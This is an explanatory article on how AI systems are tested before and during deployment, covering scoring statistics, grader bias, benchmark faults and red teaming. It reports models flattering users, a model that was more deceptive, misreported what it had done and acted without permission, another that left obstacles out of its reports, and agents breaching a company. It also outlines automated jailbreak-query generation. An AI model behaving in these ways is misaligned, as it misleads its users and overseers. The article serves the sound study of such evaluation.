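# Testing AI Systems Before and During Deployment

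## What is tested, and at what stage

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are the most familiar kind. Companies that sell such software test it both before release and while people use it. They score it on stored questions, ask staff and outsiders to try to make it fail, give it to a small share of users, and monitor it after full release. The results help them decide whether to release a new version, hold it back, or withdraw it.

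### No specification to check against

Testers have to examine a language model, the kind of network inside a chatbot, from outside, by giving it inputs and looking at what it returns. In a payroll program, somebody wrote the rule for overtime, so a tester can find the line and compare it with the employment contract. A language model's behavior depends on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can yet read those numbers as a list of rules to check against a specification.

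A test only helps if the tester can tell a good output from a bad one. Software researchers call any procedure for doing this a test oracle, and they call the lack of one the test oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a function D that takes a record of what the tester did and how the system responded, and returns true (acceptable) or false. For a program that squares its input i, the oracle checks that the output o satisfies o = i². They compare real oracles with a perfect oracle G, the "ground truth", which always gives the right answer and which nobody has outside trivial cases. A real oracle is sound if it accepts only what G accepts (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything G accepts (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). In general, a tester cannot have an oracle that is both sound and complete.

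Even answers to very easy questions can be hard to grade automatically. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, points out that "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris serves as France's capital" carry the same information. A grader that requires one exact wording will fail a correct answer phrased differently, so it is sound but incomplete. If the developer loosens it to accept any answer containing "Paris", it will also pass "Paris is not the capital of France".

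The problem is older than machine learning. Most testers in industry, as Barr and colleagues note, have no formal specification and end up checking outputs by hand. With ordinary software, though, somebody could usually write the specification if they took the trouble. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) locates the added difficulty in the learning itself: the developer cannot specify the output in advance, because the model has to learn it. (Often that is why the developer chose to train a model at all.)

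In 1982, Elaine Weyuker described the pseudo-oracle, a workaround for programs whose correct output nobody knows, in which testers run several programs that satisfy the same specification and look for disagreements. This doesn't carry over to chatbots, which have no such specification. Testers can instead use a metamorphic relation, a known relation between the outputs for related inputs, which the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists. For example, a chatbot's answers to the same question in two wordings should agree. Disagreement exposes a fault, but agreement is only weak evidence that the answers are correct, because the model can make the same mistake both times.

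The same input can also produce different outputs. Commey names numerical differences in hardware and the way servers batch requests among the causes, and these operate even at temperature zero, which should remove randomness. A single pass on a test case is therefore weak evidence that the system will pass next time. Much of what people ask may also have no ground truth, since a terse answer that suits one person can seem rude to another. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

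Developers now often use another model to judge test results. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on language models as judges of software, finds that many of their verdicts are not based on a specification. When a model relies only on what it learned in training, its verdict can be wrong without any sign of the error.

### Model and system

The model is the trained network. The system is the model plus its instructions, tools, memory, filters and the software that serves it to users. People who use a product interact with the whole system, whose behaviour can change a great deal even if the model stays the same.

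In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in public posts on the social network X. xAI apologized and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, "independent of the underlying language model", that was active for 16 hours, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation, had mistakenly included an outdated instruction that led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts around it, including extremist ones. xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt, as Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, so on this account neither the fault nor the fix involved changing the model itself.

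The account probably understates the network's role, since instructions can only bring out what a network is able to produce. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* reproduces a post from a few days later in which Musk complained that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) also thought that training had likely played a part.

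Commey offers cleaner evidence on a much smaller scale. In one of his tests, a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had to answer from supplied documents and cite them properly. It passed 26 of 30 cases at first and 9 after he appended some generic rules to the user's prompt. Thirty cases on a local machine are weak evidence about any commercial product, but the model did stay fixed here, so the drop came from a prompt change that looked like an improvement.

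A developer who tests only the model can miss the failure that users will see. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, shows how the same weakness can cause different failures in different systems. In a general-purpose model, hallucination (the confident invention of facts) may produce a false historical claim. In a customer-service chatbot, it may produce a refund policy that the company does not have, and a system that can take actions may then process the wrong refund. The institute therefore tells testers to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, and warns that a high score on a public leaderboard does not make a model fit for deployment.

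Much of the existing work on testing AI has dealt with the safety of underlying models rather than the reliability of finished applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a scheme that responded to this by pairing 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, also distinguishes tests that examine only a model's outputs from tests that examine how those outputs affect users' behaviour, decisions or connected systems.

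### The stages of a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes how the company reviewed ChatGPT updates at the time. OpenAI published it days after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the chatbot flatter its users.

Review begins with a candidate model. To make one, OpenAI trains a pre-trained network further on examples of good responses and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. An update often combines many small adjustments. Staff test each adjustment independently, then merge them into one model and test that too, because adjustments that each look beneficial can have a bad effect together.

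Offline evaluation scores the candidate on stored cases, without live users. OpenAI used datasets on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Running the same cases on the old and new versions is also an easy way to catch a regression, a fall in quality caused by a change to the system.

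Staff then talk to the model. OpenAI informally called this stage "vibe checks". Experienced model designers spent significant time with each candidate and judged whether it felt helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. The Model Spec is probably the nearest thing ChatGPT has to a specification, but OpenAI wrote that applying it involved "judgment and taste".

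OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. The company also tested the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It tested for hallucination and deception too, but used those tests more to track overall progress than to stop a release. For models near the frontier of capability, it added a check for severe dangers such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it used red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately search for inputs or situations that make the system fail.

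OpenAI released each candidate that passed the safety checks to a small number of real users in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one of two versions and compares the outcomes. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Software companies also use canary releases, which likewise send a small share of traffic to the new version first, but do so to limit how many people a bad version can reach before somebody withdraws it, rather than to measure which version does better.

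In May 2025, OpenAI had no formal rule requiring it to stop a launch over a problem with the model's usual behavior, such as flattery. It used its judgement to weigh offline evaluation scores, staff impressions and A/B test results, and good scores or A/B results could outweigh a tester's concerns.

After full release, developers monitor how the system behaves in use and sometimes roll it back, returning users to an earlier version. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took around 24 hours, and the company had already rewritten the system prompt as a stopgap. As the Grok case also showed, the instructions are the quickest part of a system to change.

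### What OpenAI has changed since

In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could measure them only by proxy or when A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and, in some cases, to run an opt-in "alpha" phase with users before launch.

The best public evidence that the promise has had some force dates from September 2026, when OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It would also push ahead with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to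 outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

However, a worse result on such a test does not always stop a release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card (its public safety report) for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The model did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what people intend, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI still released it. It seems that tests of behaviour can now block a launch, but the company still decides how bad a result must be to do so.

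OpenAI has also added stages. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces deployment simulation, which gives a candidate model the openings of real past conversations and examines its next replies. When OpenAI described the method in June 2026, it was still using deliberately challenging prompts for launch decisions. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned that month to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before the public, at the request of the Trump administration.

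More fundamentally, OpenAI now treats models as potentially dangerous before release. The 2025 procedure assessed a finished candidate model to decide whether to release it to users. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, breached the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, divides the process into research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, and says it now believes frontier training should run without live internet access.

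Nearly everything above is OpenAI's description of itself. Outsiders may soon be able to check more of it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors with access to the company's internal models and systems. Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

### When the inputs change

Tests that use stored questions or replayed conversations assume that future users will ask roughly what the test contains. This assumption can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had not seen as much even a year before.

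Suppose, for example, that a chatbot gives acceptable answers to 60% of requests for personal advice and to 95% of everything else. If personal advice makes up 2% of the test cases, the overall score is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 95%, or about 94%. If personal advice grows to 20% of real use, users get acceptable answers 88% of the time, even though nobody has changed the model or the system. The developer would not see this drop in the offline score, which stays at about 94% until the test set changes.

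Releasing a new version can itself shift how people use the model, because they try things with a more capable model that they would not have bothered to ask its predecessor. OpenAI acknowledges this source of error in its work on deployment simulation. More testing before release cannot eliminate it, because some of the inputs do not exist until the product is out.

### Two questions a test may answer

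Some of the tests in OpenAI's procedure concern how a product will behave for its current users, such as how often it invents a refund policy or flatters someone who needed an honest answer. Ordinary use supplies much of the evidence for these. Other tests concern whether a more capable system could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the areas as offensive cyber operations; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In these areas, testers need to know the worst the system can do before users find out.

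A single release can raise both. The system card that Mowshowitz quotes includes the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes left obstacles out of its reports, and OpenAI's judgement that the model meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities. Better reporting would make the model a more dependable assistant but would not change its ability to attack computer systems.

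## Fixed test sets and how they are scored

Scores on a fixed set of tasks are usually a developer's first evidence of how a change affected the system. They can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the system's quality, mainly chance.

### Tasks, trials, graders and scores

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI developer Anthropic, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at a task. Because outputs vary between runs, developers often run several trials of each task. A grader decides whether each attempt passed. With an agent, the grader can examine the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, or the outcome, which is the state in which the agent left its environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight but the airline's database contains no reservation, a grader that reads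 only the final message will pass the attempt.

The aggregate score is usually the share of tasks passed, averaged over trials. This average can obscure how reliable an agent is. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, but the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is only 0.75³, or 42%. Pass@k is useful for a programmer who can try several suggestions and keep the one that works, while pass^k is the better guide for a bank's customers, who each get one attempt and expect it to work.

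### How much of a score is chance

Suppose a chatbot passes 350 of 500 tasks, a score of 70%. On another 500 tasks of the same kind it would probably have scored a little higher or lower, and the standard error measures by how much. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it by treating the tasks as a random draw from a much larger population of possible tasks. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks,

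SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

which here is √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 66% to 74%.

Now suppose the next version is really 3 points worse. (Anthropic found a drop of about this size, 3%, in Claude Code, its coding assistant.) If the developer tests the new version on 500 new tasks, both versions' scores have sampling error, and the standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 2.05²), or 2.9 points. At the usual 5% level, a difference is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 2.9, or 5.7 points. With a true drop of 3 points, only about 18% of such comparisons would show a significant fall.

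Miller's formula for the number of tasks needed is, in simplified form,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

Here δ is the drop to detect, 0.03, and V is the variance of the difference between the versions on a single task. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. If the versions are tested on separate samples and both pass rates are assumed to be 70% for simplicity, V is 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42, so the developer needs about 3,660 tasks for each version.

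Running both versions on the same tasks requires far fewer tasks. Much of the variation in a score comes from some tasks being harder than others, and this variation cancels in the comparison. Only the tasks whose result changes provide information about the difference. Suppose 10% of the tasks change result, with 6.5% going from pass to fail and 3.5% from fail to pass, a net drop of 3 points. The difference on each task is then −1, 0 or +1, its variance is 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.099, and about 860 tasks are enough to detect the drop.

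| Comparison | V | Tasks needed | Chance that 500 tasks reveal the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 0.42 | 3,660 per version | 18% |
| Same tasks, 20% change outcome | 0.199 | 1,740 | 32% |
| Same tasks, 10% change outcome | 0.099 | 860 | 57% |
| Same tasks, 5% change outcome | 0.049 | 430 | 86% |

Pairing saves more when the two versions are more similar. If their results on each task were independent, about 43% of tasks would change outcome and pairing would save nothing.

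Since n is inversely proportional to the square of δ, large effects take few tasks to detect. Detecting a 30-point improvement takes 37 tasks per version, about a hundredth as many as a 3-point drop, which fits Anthropic's advice that a team can begin with 20 to 50. Small drops also take fewer tasks to detect when the pass rate is near 100%. To detect a fall from 98% to 95%, a developer needs about 585 tasks per version, even with separate samples. This is one reason to keep a separate regression suite of tasks that the system already passes, as Anthropic recommends.

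All these figures assume the tasks are independent. If a developer writes ten paraphrases of each of 50 questions, the result may be closer to 50 tasks than to 500. Miller recalculated the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and found it was three times as large as the simple formula gave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, so all versions of a question stay together.

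Testing many things at once also raises the risk of false positives. A developer who tracks 20 unrelated test sets at the 5% level has a 64% chance of seeing at least one "significant" change when nothing has changed. The software library in *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every comparison a user runs, whether or not the user reports it.

### Running the same test twice

Part of the sampling error comes from the choice of tasks and part from the model, which can answer the same task differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only prediction noise, but Wang found that prediction noise is typically the larger part in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the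 difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce prediction noise, partly because this changes the behaviour under test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. They ran each model with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of the ten runs of the same combination, and temperature zero did not reliably narrow the gap.

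In one case, two temperature-zero runs of the same model began with the same 93 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). They diverged at the 94th, where one run began to look for a particular class in the code and the other began to check the source code in general. The first run then searched a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

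Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for an agent with typical variation, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 full runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Many papers report gains of 2 or 3 points from a single run, so some of those gains are probably luck. Some leaderboards now require repeated runs. Terminal-Bench 2.1, another test of coding agents, requires at least five trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

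However, repeated runs on the same 500 tasks measure only prediction noise. That is enough if the developer only wants to know whether the new version does worse on those tasks. A claim about similar tasks also has to account for data noise, and Wang criticises evaluations that leave it out.

Repeating a test can also show where a system is fragile. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent on 32 test points. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The average quality score varied little between runs (a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale), so the average alone would have revealed little of this instability.

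### Testing without a known answer

When nobody knows the right answer, a developer can use the metamorphic relations described earlier. These tests take two main forms, whose usual names come from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020). An invariance test changes something irrelevant in the input and checks that the output stays the same in substance. A directional expectation test changes something relevant and checks that the output changes in the expected direction.

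A shop's chatbot might handle refund requests under a policy that allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. Its decision should stay the same if the customer's name changes from Anna to Ahmed, but an offer of a refund should become a refusal if the purchase date changes from 20 days ago to 40. The developer can score both tests without writing a reference answer, as long as there is a way to tell whether a reply offers or refuses a refund.

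The score is the share of pairs in which the expected relation fails. For an invariance test, this number needs a baseline, because the chatbot may decide differently on two identical requests. If its decision changes in 6% of pairs when the requests are identical and in 7% when the name differs, the name probably matters very little. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a similar control, which compares two samples from the same model, so any apparent effect must be noise.

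Irrelevant changes to how a test is presented can greatly affect scores, at least for some models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points. It also cites Alzahrani and colleagues, who found that small changes in the order of answer options moved models by up to eight places on the leaderboard of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In Messing's own MMLU experiment, accuracy varied much less, from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt.

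Whoever writes an invariance test has to decide which changes are irrelevant. Changing a customer's city should not affect a refund for a broken kettle, unless consumer law differs between the two cities. Some reported failures will turn out to be the test writer's mistakes.

### Code, people and models as graders

Most of what precedes assumes that the grader is right. Graders written as ordinary code are fast, cheap and consistent, but the correct answers they reject can distort a score badly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether an agent can reproduce published scientific results. A researcher then found that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce some of the results exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose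 to 95%. (Both changes went in together, so Anthropic's account does not show how much of the rise came from each.)

In a test for dangerous capabilities, a score that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high, because it makes the system look less capable than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that bugs can stop an agent from solving a task, so testers who look only at pass rates underestimate the agent. AISI therefore increasingly analyses transcripts as well. Anthropic likewise does not take a score at face value until somebody has read some of the transcripts.

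For open-ended text, such as a reply to an upset customer, developers use people or another model. People are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Model graders are cheaper and can read thousands of replies, but a developer first has to check them against people, and the obvious measure, the share of cases on which the two agree, can mislead badly. Suppose a person and a model each grade the same 100 replies:

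| | Model: pass | Model: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: pass | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Person: fail | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 replies. But since each passes 90% of replies, they would often agree even if both graded at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, who built support agents for the financial company Nubank, give the formula as

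κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Gupta and colleagues treat values above about 0.8 as high. A model that passed every reply would also agree with the person 90% of the time, and its kappa would be 0.

Kappa depends on how common failures are. If half the replies had been bad, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The table is therefore worth checking as well as kappa. Here the model missed five of the ten bad replies the person found, which matters a good deal to a developer looking for failures. Kappa also measures only agreement, so two graders who make the same mistakes will get a high value.

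Gupta and colleagues list some known biases of model graders. A grader may favour an answer because of its position when comparing two (position bias), because it is longer (verbosity bias), or because the grader wrote it (self-enhancement bias). Graders' judgements also depend on the exact wording of the grading instructions. A developer can test for position bias by swapping the two answers, which amounts to an invariance test of the grader. Anthropic recommends grading each quality separately and letting the grader answer "Unknown", and it calibrates model graders against human experts.

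Verbosity bias is a particular problem when the new version of a product simply writes more, because the grader may score it higher even if users find it no better. Schultzberg (2026) shows more generally, in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, that a grader can make a harmful change look beneficial, and so reverse a release decision, if it is more accurate on one version than on the other.

A larger test set does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of grader. Messing had three models grade 141 replies from a safety test and separated the sources of uncertainty in the average score. Differences between the graders, including disagreements over particular replies and differences in how the prompt affected their grades, accounted for 73% of the variance. In this application and another on political ideology, standard errors that ignored such sources were 53% to 70% too small, so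 the real uncertainty was roughly two to three times what a developer would have reported. Using three graders and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers in SWE-bench

Programming tests look as if they should avoid these problems, since code either passes or fails. OpenAI's two audits of 2026 suggest otherwise.

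Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a problem that programmers have already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Its solution must pass hidden tests, which check that the problem is fixed and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI made the set in 2024 and meant it to be free of flawed tasks. It worked with engineers who reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers reviewing each task, and kept 500.

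OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, those that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behavior the description did not specify. One description mentions a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also cover two others.

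The figure of 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model had trouble with them. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. The audit also had little chance of finding tests that accept wrong solutions, because the engineers never saw the tasks that o3 solved every time.

OpenAI also looked for contamination, meaning that a model was trained on the test material. OpenAI suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that the parameter was probably added around version 4.1 of the software, which the model could have learned from the published release notes.

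OpenAI then built an automated probe in which GPT-5 questioned another model for up to 15 turns about each task to find out what that model had memorized. GPT-5 had the task's description, official fix and tests. A grader model rated how much task-specific information the answers contained. In the cases rated as strong contamination, another grader checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. All three models probed (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini produced the official fix for one task when given little more than the task's identification number.

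The transcripts are convincing evidence that some of the material leaked into training, but they do not show how much the leak raised any model's score. OpenAI reports evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, though it did not publish a contamination rate for each model or an estimate of the effect on scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later audited SWE-bench Pro too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and only those were examined further. OpenAI's software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew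 its recommendation.

The best models had by then reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 sound ones remain, so at least 56 of those passes came from broken tasks. With the engineers' count, it is at least 105. Some of those broken tasks will have had tests that accepted an incomplete fix. The engineers picked this fault most often for 9.4% of the benchmark. In other tasks, a model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required. The faults can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, and a reader cannot correct the published score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

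OpenAI did these audits, and it also sells models that the benchmarks rank. It chose the first sample based on its own model's failures, and used its own models to probe its competitors' for contamination. A company in this position has more reason to look for tests that are unfair to its models than for tests that are too easy on them. The second audit was better because it looked for both kinds of fault. OpenAI also published examples that others can check against public code, found contamination in its own model, and admitted that its recommended replacement was faulty. An audit by someone without a model on the leaderboard, using a random sample of all the tasks, including the ones that models pass, would still be more reassuring.

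Private test sets, which OpenAI now favours, make leaks less likely, but outsiders then cannot look for faults like these.

### What the score stands for

A score can be precise, correctly graded and uncontaminated, and still measure something other than the quality it is named for. Researchers call the match between what a test measures and what it claims to measure construct validity. Miller's error bars show only how far a score might move with another draw of similar tasks, so they cannot establish construct validity. Messing likewise distinguishes the reliability of a measurement, which his method estimates, from its validity, which requires outside evidence.

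When Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot, it had to account for models that search too often. If every task in the set requires a search, a model that searches for everything gets full marks, although users would find it slow and irritating. The team therefore added questions that the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. The larger set comes closer to measuring judgement about when to search. Similarly, the software company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests covered only code written in a single attempt and did not measure the model's gains on longer tasks. The scores may have been accurate for single attempts, but they were a poor measure of the coding ability that mattered to Qodo.

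The direct way to check validity is to compare the score with the outcome it is supposed to reflect. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compares models' ratings of school lesson transcripts with value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher's pupils learn. It divides the error among the rating model, the prompt, the item on the rating form and the lesson itself. These sources of error call for different remedies. A developer can change the model or the prompt, but if all the models make the same errors about the same lessons, replacing one with another does not help, and a high kappa between them would not show that their ratings are valid.

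Models that score equally well on a valid test set can still behave differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many such models. They trained the same image classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training. The resulting models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but differed much more on distorted pictures and, in a medical application, on photographs of the eye from a type of camera absent from the training data.

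*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020) describes a starker case in language. The researchers trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested whether the copies could recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on items of this kind ranged from 0% to 66%, and a developer could not have used the standard scores to identify the copies that did better.

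These are small models by current standards, and companies do not train 100 copies of a large chatbot to compare them, but they do choose between candidates with similar scores. Bjarnason and colleagues tested two models with similar scores, though these were not copies from one training procedure. With the same harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks at the first attempt and Devstral-2, at temperature zero, solved 35.4%. Given five attempts, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once and Devstral-2 solved about 60%. Devstral-2 is therefore the better choice for a programmer who can retry, but it is probably less consistent on any given task.

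Adding more tasks of the same kind would not have revealed the difference between the copies of BERT. Researchers found it only after someone suspected a problem with word order and wrote a test for it.

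## Red teaming, expert testing and rare failures

Red teamers start from suspicions like the one about word order, and they may test them with inputs that no ordinary user would send. They can find faults that no stored test covers, but estimating how often those faults will affect users requires different evidence.

### How testers search

OpenAI asks its red teamers to test the system against known harms and to discover new ones. To test for a known harm, a tester needs a description of the forbidden result that is clear enough for two people to agree on whether an attempt succeeded. A brief that narrow would hinder the search for unknown harms.

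Access also affects what testers can find. A tester who can only send prompts and read replies sees about as much as a user does. One who can see the model's probabilities for possible next words can measure how close a refusal came to being a harmful answer. A tester who has the model's weights, the numbers set in training, can alter the model itself.

Models can write the attacks too. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues had a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tuned only to be helpful, write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous questions in chemistry and biology. They instructed it to lead the target model towards the answer without revealing it. They discarded any query that contained a key word from the answer, since a real attacker would not know the answer yet.

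When an attempt works, the tester has to save enough for somebody else to repeat it, including the whole conversation, the system's version and settings, and the number of attempts, since the same prompt may produce a failure only once in a thousand tries. After a fix, the developer can keep the prompt as a regression test. OpenAI similarly tests later models on real users' prompts that once led a model to misbehave. These "Challenging Prompts", which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, predict changes in real use less well than representative conversations do.

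A regression test of this kind can pass by luck. If a prompt produced the failure 1% of the time, a single retry will pass 99% of the time even if nobody has fixed anything. The failure may also persist with other wordings of the prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, they estimated that the chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and about 1 in 700 with the worst rewording. A developer who retests only the original wording could wrongly conclude that the model is safe on that subject.

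### Hands-on testing by experts

The "vibe checks" described earlier are less targeted than red teaming, so staff can notice whatever seems wrong, including problems nobody has thought to write a test for. Their impressions are hard to weigh against a table of scores because they usually come without a count, a baseline or an error bar.

Counting failures is of limited help when the sample is small. Suppose a tester has 40 conversations with the new version of a chatbot and finds it too flattering in six of them, compared with one in 40 for the old version. A sixfold rise in flattery would matter a great deal to users, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. An expert who reads every reply closely will rarely get through enough conversations to prove a difference of this size, let alone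 a smaller one.

Before a release, a developer may have to weigh a precise score that measures the wrong quality against a vague doubt about the right one. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on the scores and released a GPT-4o update that some testers felt was slightly off. It later promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, but that doesn't settle how much a tester's doubt should count. One reasonable approach is to delay the release briefly while several testers compare unlabelled replies from both versions and write down what bothers them before they see any scores. The developer can then build a test for that fault.

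### What a clean result rules out

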